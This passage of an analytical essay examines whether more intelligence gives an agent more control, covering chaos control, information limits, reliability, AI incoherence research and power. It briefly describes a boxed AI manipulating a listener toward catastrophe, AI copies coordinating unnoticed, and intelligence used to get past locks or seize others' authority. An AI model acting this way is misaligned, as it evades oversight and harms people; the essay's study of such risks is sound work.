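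That version assumes perfect measurements and a limited communication link to the controller. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for imperfect sensors. If the new information in each observation averages less than R, no method of estimation or control can keep the average squared deviation bounded. Slightly more than R may not be enough when the remaining uncertainty doesn't follow a bell curve.

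### Controlling chaos with small pushes

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how an agent could exploit chaos. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are repeating patterns that it would follow for ever if nothing disturbed it. The method holds the system on one of them:

1. Record the system's behaviour and look for places where it almost repeats itself, which reveal some of the unstable orbits. No equations for the system are necessary.
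2. Choose the orbit that gives the best performance.
3. Use the records to estimate how fast small deviations from that orbit grow or shrink, and how a slight change in some adjustable setting shifts the orbit.
4. Wait until the system wanders close to the orbit by itself.
5. Adjust the setting slightly so that the system's next state lies on a path that leads into the orbit.
6. Observe the system again on each cycle and repeat the correction if noise has moved it.

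In the logistic map with r = 3.7825, the simplest such orbit is the fixed point 0.7356, which the map leaves unchanged. A small deviation from it changes sign and grows by a factor of 1.78 at each step. If x is 0.7406, the next value is 0.7266, which is further from the fixed point. Raising r to 3.828 for one step makes the next value 0.7354 instead, so a 1.2 per cent change in r cancels nearly all the deviation.

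Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can be an advantage. Small adjustments can keep a chaotic system on any of many different orbits, whereas in a system with one stable cycle they alter that cycle only slightly. This gives an agent more control in the third sense, the range of outcomes it can bring about. Within a year, experimenters had used the method to hold a physical system on either of two orbits and switch between them at will.

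Control can prevent some outcomes without steering a system onto a particular orbit. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) studies a noisy model of a moving fluid that, left alone, would eventually settle into steady rotation in one direction or the other. Small pushes keep the fluid from settling, and its motion stays chaotic.

Touchette and Lloyd applied their theorem on information and control to the logistic map. If every available value of r is chaotic, a blind agent can at best choose the one that least spreads out the values of x, which still spread out. An agent that observes x needs at least λ bits per step to keep x within a given interval, because it must locate x in a part of the interval small enough to fit inside the interval after stretching by a factor of 2^λ. With λ = 0.59, keeping x within an interval 0.01 wide requires locating it in a part no wider than 0.0066.

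They tested this on about 10,000 simulated sequences for each of four targets. With a sensor that rounded its readings, the method came close to the limit. With random errors in the readings, x varied considerably more than the limit required, because the controller treated each reading as correct. In one run they switched the control off after 100 steps, and the instability returned immediately.

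The figure of 0.59 bits is too low for this target because it averages the stretching over all the numbers the map visits. Near 0.7356, deviations grow by a factor of 1.78 per step, so holding x there takes at least log₂ 1.78, or 0.83, bits per step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* reports this local form of the data-rate theorem for nonlinear systems.

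The controller in these examples multiplies a deviation by a fixed number and adds the result to r, which takes hardly any intelligence. Choosing the orbit and the multiplier takes more, but a better rule helps only until it reaches the limit, as with the noisy thermometer.

### When corrections don't work

An agent can't make corrections if it acts only once. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* describes a story about an AI system confined to a box. The system says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. If the system can't intervene again, its uncertainty grows with each event, and chaos prevents it from reliably causing the outcome it wants. It would do better to recruit someone who shared its aim and could correct errors along the way.

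Waiting for the right moment can also fail. The method of Ott and colleagues relies on the system eventually coming back close to the chosen orbit, but a war may never return to an earlier state. Even when the system does return, weaker pushes mean a longer wait, because they work only when the system is very close to the orbit. By their formula, cutting the maximum push to a tenth in their numerical example makes the average wait about 15 times as long.

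Weak pushes also can't bring back a system that has moved too far from its target state. If the agent in the logistic map can change r by at most 0.04, it can correct deviations of up to about 0.01. Larger deviations grow even when the agent changes r by the full 0.04.

Prediction can sometimes make up for slow reactions. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) considered systems that change at least as fast as the controller can measure them and respond. Their controller calculates each push one or more cycles before it is due, but errors grow in the meantime. Near the target in the logistic map, they grow by a factor of 1.78 at each step, so with a delay of three steps the agent needs readings 5.7 times as accurate to achieve the same result. A more intelligent agent can make good use of the time it has, but it can't avoid this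 loss of accuracy.

Controlling the brain may require information and corrections to arrive too fast. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports that during an epileptic seizure, the brain's electrical activity loses one bit of predictability every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Controlling even one such chaotic variable would therefore take two or three bits of information per second. AI Impacts adds that the controller's signals must be of the same kind as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies. If those disturbances come from individual atoms in the brain, nobody could correct them from outside.

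This is a good argument that no one could control every detail of someone's brain activity, but a weaker argument that no one could influence what they do. Someone who wants a friend to come to dinner doesn't need to know when each of the friend's neurons will fire. AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance, and that a non-chaotic level between atoms and behaviour could average out the small disturbances. It also reports that researchers disagree about whether normal brain recordings show chaos.

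Nobody has shown that small pushes can control the weather outside simplified models. In *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024), small pushes keep Lorenz's three-variable model in one of its two regions. Planning further ahead makes the pushes smaller, because they have more time to grow. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) found no published work that had applied this approach to a realistic simulation of the atmosphere. It also criticises earlier studies of cyclone control for treating one simulation as the truth, even beyond the time when forecasts become unreliable. Because nobody knows a real storm's exact state, those studies couldn't reliably identify small pushes that would work on one.

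### Avoiding or changing the system

An agent often doesn't need to control a chaotic system to get what it wants. The commenter who raised the hurricane example suggested changing tax and insurance policy decades in advance so that fewer people live on exposed coasts, which would reduce the damage without a forecast of any particular storm. Other commenters proposed adding more flippers to the pinball machine or moving the ball with a magnet. Heninger would exclude such changes from his game, but outside games an agent is usually allowed to alter the system.

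Changing the system can make observation unnecessary. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over at the slightest disturbance, but shaking its pivot up and down fast enough keeps it upright. Small deviations stop growing, so a blind policy is enough. Touchette and Lloyd's requirement of λ bits doesn't apply here, because it assumes every available action leaves the system chaotic.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos proves too much, since it would also show that humans can't make successful long-term plans. Defenders could answer that humans have already found most of the predictable parts of the world. The post replies that this would be very hard to show, because defenders would have to rule out every way of avoiding or altering chaotic systems. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims to have proved a general limit on control. But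 it doesn't show that many of these ways remain to be found, and an agent that found one might still lack the means to use it.

How much control an agent can gain from greater intelligence therefore depends largely on whether it can find ways to change λ. Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast lasts 40 days. To extend the forecast to 80 days through better measurement alone, the agent would need readings a million times as accurate. If it instead found a way to make errors double every four days, it could forecast 80 days ahead with its existing instruments, and would need only half as much information per day to keep the system under control.

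## Reliability: hitting a target once and hitting it every time

A professional pinball player who keeps a ball in play for days makes thousands of good shots in a row. To have an even chance of making 1,000 in a row, a player must miss no more than about one shot in 1,440 on average. Someone who has watched a single good shot can't tell whether the player is anywhere near that reliable.

Optimisation power has the same limitation, because it scores a single outcome. If a lottery sells ten million tickets and one wins, the winner scores 23 bits. A person named before the draw would almost certainly not score that much by luck, but we hear of the winner only because she won. A second draw would distinguish an ordinary winner, whose chance is again one in ten million, from someone who had rigged the machine.

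Establishing that an agent is reliable takes many trials. An agent with a success rate of only 5 per cent has one chance in 20 of succeeding at its first attempt. For ten successes in a row to be at least that likely, the success rate must be at least 74 per cent, and for a hundred in a row it must be at least 97 per cent. By the same standard, showing that the success rate is at least 99.9 per cent takes about 3,000 successes in a row, which is not possible for events such as wars.

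Averages can also hide differences in reliability. An agent that gets 10 or 0 with equal probability has the same average as one that always gets 5. If each needs 5 a month for rent and can't save, the steady agent always pays, while the other has one chance in 4,096 of paying every month for a year. But if anything less than 10 is useless, the steady agent always fails. And if the numbers are utilities, neither agent has reason to prefer the other's position. Reliability matters most when a goal requires many successes together, and Garrabrant's measure suits such goals because it keeps rising as success approaches certainty.

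### Reaching the target from many starting points

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) makes reliability part of the definition of optimisation. In an optimising system, part of the world "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations" from any point in a much larger set, the basin, despite disturbances along the way. The lottery winner fails this test because the same ticket would have lost in almost any other draw.

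A ball released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. That is the target state, and the positions inside the rim are its basin. A nudge on the way down only delays the ball, but a push over the rim takes it out of the basin, so the system is reliable only for disturbances up to a certain size.

A person building a house also passes. The target is any finished house that fits the plan, and the basin includes nearly every arrangement of the bricks and timber on the site. If the wind blows down a wall, the builder rebuilds it. Flint treats the builder and the materials as one system, which avoids Demski's problem of deciding which part of the world is the agent. We still face that problem if we want to know what the builder contributes, because we then have to compare the site with and without the builder.

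Greater intelligence might let a builder complete the same house from more starting points, without making the house any better. A builder who followed a fixed list of movements would succeed only if every delivery arrived on time and in order. A more intelligent builder could change the order of work or replace a missing part, but still couldn't build a brick house without bricks.

Flint's definition doesn't require any thinking. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) instead defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through options for good ones. By that definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching. Flint's definition also excludes the bottle cap, because water outside a capped bottle doesn't move in, so the basin is hardly larger than the target. Only Flint's definition includes the ball in the bowl, which ends up at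 the bottom without searching.

Flint gives no rule for how small the target must be. A drop of ink in a glass of water spreads out wherever it starts, but this target isn't small, because nearly all arrangements of the ink count as spread out. We have to choose a cut-off somewhere between the ink and the ball. The definition leaves out preferences, so a thermostat jammed at 16 degrees meets it as well as one fixed at 20. It also sets no limit on failures, so it's unclear whether a chess champion who wins 95 per cent of her games reaches the target predictably.

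### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski argues that "optimisation" covers two kinds of process, which he illustrates with examples but does not formally define. Selection compares several options and picks one, while control steers a single course of events as it unfolds. *Control vs Selection* cites his example of a heat-seeking missile, which keeps turning towards more heat until, with luck, it reaches its target. Someone who could teleport anywhere and back could find the same target by selection, visiting many places before choosing one.

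Building a house involves both selection and control. An architect selects by comparing blueprints, and she can do most of that work in her head or on paper. The builder then exercises control by laying real bricks.

They become reliable in different ways. If the architect produces a good design one time in ten, she can draw 44 and be 99 per cent sure of having at least one good design among them. In general, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

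1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success at each attempt. A missile that hits one time in ten doesn't get 44 attempts. It can become more reliable only by sensing its errors and correcting them before it arrives.

Selection also needs an accurate check. If half of the designs that look sound on paper would collapse when built, and the architect can't tell which, drawing more of them won't raise her success rate above 50 per cent. Greater intelligence can therefore improve reliability by making the check more accurate, even if the first ideas are no better.

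*Risks from Learned Optimization* restricts the word "optimiser" to systems that do selection, and Demski doubts that this was obviously the right choice. This definition would exclude thermostats and missiles, which can be very reliable. How much control an agent has depends more on its success rate than on whether it does selection.

### Are more intelligent agents less consistent?

Yudkowsky's argument from intelligence to control assumes that the agent's ranking of outcomes is stable. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, proposed that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He pointed out that humans seem to be the cleverest animals, yet they pursue shifting goals and often sabotage themselves. He also argued that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a severe constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes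 more complex.

To test this, he recruited 14 people he knew, all of whom had a PhD or were working towards one. Four of them listed 60 entities in all, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people, one of whom had also compiled a list, then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

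This is weak evidence because it records a few people's opinions of behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Their rankings of intelligence agreed fairly well, but their rankings of coherence differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein said this disagreement should make readers suspicious of what he had measured. He also suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because people understand fewer of their actions.

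His question about coherence may have combined separate things: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it undermines itself. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) argued that the first two make people think of simple, specific aims, so they judge a thermostat more coherent than Google. Self-sabotage is different, and the commenter's example is someone who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment without changing their approach. An agent with complicated goals could look incoherent by the first test but never undermine itself.

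Even if the hypothesis is true, more intelligent agents may still have more control. Sohl-Dickstein describes an agent's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that applies 80 per cent coherently has 8 effective units, while one with 100 units that applies 30 per cent coherently has 30. Another commenter said that Google was probably more coherent with fewer than ten employees but can do far more now.

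One reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that the essay's conclusion about risk rests on an unstated premise that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also the more coherent planner. Yet disorganised people have driven many species extinct. A second reply, *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, suggests asking instead how much influence a system exerts on its environment. Both replies are right that the survey leaves this question open.

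### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Sohl-Dickstein had wanted to replace the rankings with measurements, and he is among the researchers who later tried. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target. Variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what the revised paper calls error-incoherence. For a thermostat meant to hold a room at 20 degrees, the figures could look like this:

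| Temperatures reached | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 22 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 18 or 22, at even odds | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 20 or 22, at even odds | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 19.9 or 20.1, at even odds | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |

The first two thermostats have equally large errors, but the one that always reaches 22 behaves as if it had a different target.

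Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken these. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (a wide range of subjects), and 500 repairs to real software from the SWE-bench benchmark. The models also answered questions about themselves, such as how they would react to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question or repair about 30 times. For multiple-choice answers, the researchers mainly used a version of the split based on the KL divergence.

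Their most consistent finding was that, on every task, the share of error from variance rose with the number of reasoning steps or actions. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so they also split each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half. On GPQA, the two halves were about equally accurate, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half.

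Model size had no such consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models had less error from both bias and variance. Their variance fell faster than their bias on easy MMLU questions, making the remaining errors more consistent, but more slowly on the hardest questions, making them less consistent. In the Gemma3 family, the share of error from variance similarly fell with size in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly in the hardest.

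In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. Each model then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of many starting points. Larger models ended closer to the bottom, but bias (consistent error) fell much faster with size than variance (inconsistent error), which means the models learned where the bottom was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

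As theory predicts, averaging o4-mini's answers on GPQA reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. If an error were half bias squared and half variance, averaging 32 answers would cut variance's share of the remaining error to 3 per cent. The model can do this because, as with the architect and her blueprints, nothing happens until it has finished all its attempts. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world usually can't return to the starting point and try again.

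### What critics made of the results

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by forum user RobertM, objects first to the word "incoherent". A model with a tiny error counts as highly incoherent if nearly all of that error comes from variance, as with the last thermostat in the table, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. This seems right, and it limits how much we can learn about control from the measure, because a system that eliminates its consistent errors first can become more reliable and more "incoherent" at the same time. One of the paper's authors accepted that the word had caused confusion, and the group changed it to "error-incoherence".

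RobertM also thinks the paper stresses the cases where larger models did worse on this measure. An author replied that in two of the three kinds of evidence on size, error-incoherence clearly rises with intelligence. But one of those two is the old survey, so the only measurements supporting that claim come from very small models imitating a simple program. The paper's own summary, that greater size doesn't reliably make errors more consistent, is easier to defend.

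The paper uses bias to represent pursuit of the wrong goal, but the small models' bias came from a lack of skill. A marksman whose shots always land to the left may have a bent sight, or he may be aiming at something else. Bias and variance are the same in either case, so separating them can't show which explanation is right.

A commenter thought the finding about length was obvious, since harder tasks cause more mistakes of every kind and give no special reason for a wrong goal to appear. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question partly answers this objection, but *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result. On many questions, a short line of reasoning can plausibly lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long one can lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever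 model was answering. The correlation between length and variation still holds, but its cause is uncertain.

Some variation isn't a mistake. Another commenter pointed out that in games that reward mixed play, such as poker, a perfect player would make different moves in identical situations. That would be a serious problem for measuring consistency by comparing moves, but it matters less for GPQA or MMLU, where every question has one right answer and a perfect model would give it each time.

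Hägele and colleagues also argue that very few possible dynamical systems act as optimisers of a fixed goal, so nobody should expect such behaviour without considerable effort. RobertM replies, quoting text generated by the language model Claude Opus 4.5, that very few possible systems write grammatical English either, yet trained models do. One of the paper's authors agreed with that text and said the argument was only that every such property takes work to achieve. AI companies are doing that work, but they are reducing errors as a whole, and the remaining errors could still be mostly bias or mostly variance.

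Success rates measure reliability more directly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. In late 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, but 80 per cent of the time only at tasks of 27 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the figures were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. Opus 4.5 therefore ranks higher at 50 per cent and lower at 80 per cent, although the difference between 27 and 32 minutes is too small to mean much. If the risk of failure had been the same in every minute of work, Opus 4.5 would have succeeded 80 per cent of the time at tasks of about 93 minutes, so it must have failed at short tasks more often than its results on long ones would suggest. Still, more capable models have also become more reliable.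 The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's task lengths at 80 per cent. All these figures are rough. METR (March 2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, describes a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, and for Claude Mythos Preview it could establish only that the length at 50 per cent was at least 16 hours.

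## Resources, access and other agents

An agent's success rate depends on its resources as well as its intelligence, so an unintelligent king can score higher on Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. Hanson raised this problem in his comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he asked how the measure differs from wealth and power.

One reply was that wealth lets people use the intelligence of others, as when someone buys a phone that engineers designed. But money also buys land and coal, which nobody designed, and soldiers may obey a king even if neither he nor they are clever.

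Yudkowsky's answer was that intelligence is efficient optimisation across many domains. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, which summarises the post where he explained this, mentions the alternative of dividing the score by the optimisation that had already gone into the agent, rather than by resources. This correction fits Hanson's question quite well, because other people's earlier work built much of what a king commands. But natural selection and teachers also optimise brains, so the correction would count a self-taught mathematician as more intelligent than an equally able one who had been to university.

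A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed defining a resource as something that can serve several goals but, once spent on one, is no longer available for the others. Money fits this definition, but knowing how to do long division doesn't, because a person can use that knowledge repeatedly. The definition therefore separates wealth from skill, but it groups authority with skill, since a judge who gives one order today can give another tomorrow.

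Hanson's own proposal, the production function, avoids having to divide the credit between skill and capital. Suppose a manager's yearly profit is 1 per cent of the firm's assets for each point of skill. An extra point then adds £10,000 a year in a firm with £1 million of assets, and £10 million in a firm with £1 billion. We can work out how much an extra point of skill adds for a given amount of assets, but it makes no sense to ask whether skill or capital produced the profit, just as it makes no sense to ask whether length or width produced the area of a field.

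### Long plans and short tasks

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence adds less as plans get longer. They accept that AI systems will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of scientific discovery. They count these as short-term tasks because people can judge a program or a bridge design on its own merits, whereas nobody can confidently judge a company's ten-year strategy until the company has tried it.

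Barak and Edelman's main reason is that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, until even the best method does no better than a rule of thumb. In the example of the line of people passing on a coin, knowing how the coin started gives a 40-percentage-point advantage over blind guessing after one person, but only 5 points after ten. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people to focus on moderately difficult questions, where effort makes the most difference.

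They also argue that an AI system would be competing against people who have AI help of their own. In their thought experiment, one firm has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI systems. Both firms have the same help with short-term tasks, so the all-AI firm gains only from better long-term strategy, where they expect intelligence to add least.

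This argument has two difficulties. First, a planner who can correct errors along the way, like the pinball player, doesn't need an accurate forecast of the distant future. Second, a small advantage in probability can still be worth a great deal. On an even-money bet of £1 billion, a 55 per cent chance of being right is worth about £100 million on average, and heads of companies and governments make decisions on that scale.

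A commenter on the essay also thought that Barak and Edelman had taken on too little of the burden of proof, because an AI system needs to find only one long-term plan that gives it a large advantage, while they would have to show that no such plan exists. The objection is correct if they mean to rule out such a plan, but they claim only that the evidence doesn't favour the possibility.

Another commenter rejected their division of jobs. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous mathematical problem, long before anyone knew whether it would work. Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof. By contrast, many companies focus on the next quarter's results. If scientists often plan further ahead than chief executives, comparing the two groups won't tell us much about long-term planning.

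Barak and Edelman also doubt that current training methods will produce good long-term planners. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and learns from the rewards it gets. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a system rewarded only for finishing will get a reward in 37 per cent of attempts at a 100-step task, but in only 0.004 per cent of attempts at a 1,000-step task. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which a company can't do. Trainers can reduce the difficulty by rewarding progress along the way. Since the essay was published, METR's estimates of the length of tasks that AI models can complete have risen from minutes to hours, but Barak and Edelman have in mind plans that take years.

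### The test scores of leaders

Their main evidence about people comes from the Swedish army, which tested most of the country's young men at about 18. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the results to the men's later careers. These are the average cognitive scores, on a scale from 1 to 9, and earnings that Barak and Edelman take from that work:

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
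|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 513 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

Every group of leaders scores lower than every other profession in the table and earns more. If skill at processing information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. They put even the heads of the largest companies at only 0.85. (Their figures seem slightly low. They put mayors at about 0.6 and members of parliament at about 0.7, while Dal Bó and colleagues report 0.68 and 0.84.)

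The test can't measure a gap of three standard deviations, because everyone in the top 4 per cent scores 9. If all these chief executives were in the top 0.1 per cent, their average would be 9, which Barak and Edelman's method would convert to 2 standard deviations. Still, their actual average of 6.7 is far below 9, so Barak and Edelman are right that big companies don't choose their leaders mainly from the top of the scale.

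These scores could arise even if the returns to intelligence don't diminish. Suppose that suitability for the job follows a bell curve, as cognitive ability does, and that the correlation between them is 0.25. Each extra standard deviation of ability then adds the same amount to a man's expected suitability, however able he already is. If companies pick the most suitable man in every thousand, the men they pick will average 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, which is almost exactly the Swedish figure. The scores are therefore good evidence that leadership depends heavily on other things, but they do little to show that intelligence stops helping beyond some point.

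Other patterns in the same data are evidence against diminishing returns. Chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, and politicians' scores rise from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Running a larger company presumably involves longer plans and more people, so Barak and Edelman's argument gives no reason to expect its chief executive to score higher.

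In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom had run a company. They compared the men's cognitive ability, height and noncognitive ability, which army psychologists rated after interviewing each man about traits such as persistence and emotional stability. Men with higher values tended to run larger companies and earn more. The relationship was nearly linear, with no clear levelling off within the range of the tests.

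But these relationships were weak. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability and in the top 5 per cent for the three traits combined. More than 100 times as many men in managerial jobs had a better combination of traits than this median but didn't become chief executive of a large company during the seven years of the study. The traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that chief executives of large companies received. Noncognitive ability was the best predictor of who became a chief executive.

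According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest that many of the smartest people may not think the pay for running a company makes up for the pressure and uncertainty. If so, the scores understate how much intelligence helps people who do want the job. Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies could do much better by hiring cleverer leaders, because companies already pay enough to attract them.

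All these data come from people, who may differ too little to show what much greater intelligence could do. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* by asking how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. Barak and Edelman reply that above a certain threshold, all computers can carry out the same computations, given enough time and memory. They think humanity has passed a similar threshold, so that what people achieve now depends more on society's resources than on any one brain. Newton, for instance, achieved more than Archimedes because he could build on more earlier work. But one machine may take much longer than another to carry out the same computation, and may finish a plan too late for it to be useful.

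*Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes a related argument, that AI systems will stay weak because the computing power needed to solve many problems rises steeply with their size. One of its objections is that a small advantage in intelligence can have disproportionate effects. For example, a player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round has about an 84 per cent chance of winning most of 101 rounds. How far this applies to a company or a war depends on how many separate contests it involves and whether one early defeat can end the series.

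### Unequal impact in science

A small fraction of scientists produces most of the high-impact research. Some people take this as evidence that returns to intelligence increase at the top, because scientists' abilities seem to differ much less than their achievements.

However, the same inequality could arise if intelligence were just one of many things that mattered. Suppose ten independent factors, such as intelligence, persistence and a lucky choice of problem, each triple a scientist's impact, and each scientist has an even chance of having each factor. In a typical group of 1,024 scientists, 56 will have at least eight of the ten factors and will account for 53 per cent of the group's total impact. Yet a scientist who gained intelligence alone would only triple their impact.

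We therefore can't tell from the unequal distribution how much intelligence contributes. To find out, researchers would have to measure ability separately and compare scientists with similar training, funding and opportunities. Even if intelligence greatly increased scientists' impact, it would not necessarily give them more control. A discovery can change the world in ways the discoverer neither foresaw nor wanted, and other people may collect the rewards.

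### Authority and trust

In *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel disputes the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains. By that definition, he argues, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel also uses the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, to show that a brilliant person may have little power.

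The definition doesn't quite imply that. Stalin's success came in one domain and depended on a state that obeyed him. Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent the same available actions and averages over many environments, so Stalin's secret police wouldn't raise his score. But Patel's main point still holds. He observes that physicists don't run the world, and he attributes Donald Trump's power to the authority the American government gives its president and to the hundreds of millions of people who regard that government as legitimate.

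Patel suggests that extreme power may correlate less with skill at abstract reasoning than with height. In the Swedish study of chief executives, however, cognitive ability predicted who became one better than height did. But running a company is a much more modest kind of power than Patel has in mind.

Patel also draws on the economist Garett Jones's finding that a person's IQ is a fairly weak guide to their income, but a country's average IQ is a good guide to how well the country does. Patel explains this by spillovers: people in more intelligent societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate on projects such as making semiconductors. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and Patel thinks they helped it build an empire even when they didn't become powerful themselves.

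The Swedish figures are consistent with the part of the contrast about individuals. Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between cognitive scores and earnings adjusted for age, education and type of work. Patel gives no figures for countries, but a stronger correlation there would be weak evidence of spillovers, because averaging over many people removes most individual luck, which can strengthen the correlation even without spillovers.

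Countries' average test scores can correlate strongly with their average incomes even if nobody's intelligence helps anyone else. Suppose that within each of many countries, test scores have a correlation of 0.2 with income, and the rest of income is luck that differs from person to person. If the standard deviation of the countries' average scores is 0.3 times that of individual scores within a country, and each country has 10,000 people, the correlation between average score and average income will be 0.99. A better test of spillovers would be whether an extra point in a country's average goes with a larger rise in income than an extra point for one person within it. Even then, wealth might be raising the scores through better schools and nutrition.

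Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI system would do so by outthinking everyone. A reply to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that this offers little reassurance, because an AI system could run as thousands of nearly identical copies, which might pursue shared goals together in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even notice. It also argues that groups with more collective intelligence generally get their way at others' expense if they also have physical opportunities to use it.

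This reply weakens the comparison with individual physicists, who have to win the cooperation of people with goals of their own. Copies might not need to bargain with one another in the same way. But they would tend to share any consistent error, and adding more copies wouldn't remove it. The reply concedes much of Patel's point through its condition about physical opportunities. It also suggests that Trump makes limited use of his authority because he doesn't understand what science and technology could do with it. If so, authority and intelligence are like the two inputs in Hanson's production function, where more of one makes the other more valuable.

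### Taking over power that others have built

In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining more access to a system than its owners intended. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* applies the idea to power in general. People build up what it calls keyholder power by filling the world with locks to which they are the key. A rich person controls a fortune because banks respond to their password or signature. On this account, the role of intelligence is to get past such locks in ways nobody planned.

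Patel is right, on this account, that the most powerful people aren't usually the most intelligent. The account differs from Patel's in treating their power as something a clever outsider might take. As the password example showed, a few bits can control a great deal, but intelligence doesn't help anyone guess a truly random password. It might help them find where someone had written it down, or persuade an employee to reset it, so how much intelligence adds depends on whether there is another way to get access.

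Without such a break-in, a head start can last a long time. The post proposes that power usually grows at a rate roughly proportional to the power someone already has. Suppose a rich heir has £1 million and earns 5 per cent a year, while a cleverer investor has £10,000 and earns 10 per cent. The investor's greater skill doubles the rate of growth, but catching up would still take 99 years, which is longer than an ordinary career.

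Defenders can use intelligence too. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with short-term AI tools could build many more formally verified computer systems, which are mathematically proven to meet their specifications. That would close some of the gaps that privilege escalation depends on. However, a proof covers only what the specification describes, so it may not protect against a faulty chip or a dishonest employee. A commenter on *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* mentions a security system based on digital keys that people can share but not forge, though the commenter notes that almost nothing physical is impossible to forge.

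Authority is harder to steal than money. Someone who learns a general's password can send an order in his name, but the officers may stop obeying once they discover the trick. To keep the power, an impostor would have to go on deceiving them or win their support, both of which depend on the trust that Patel emphasises.

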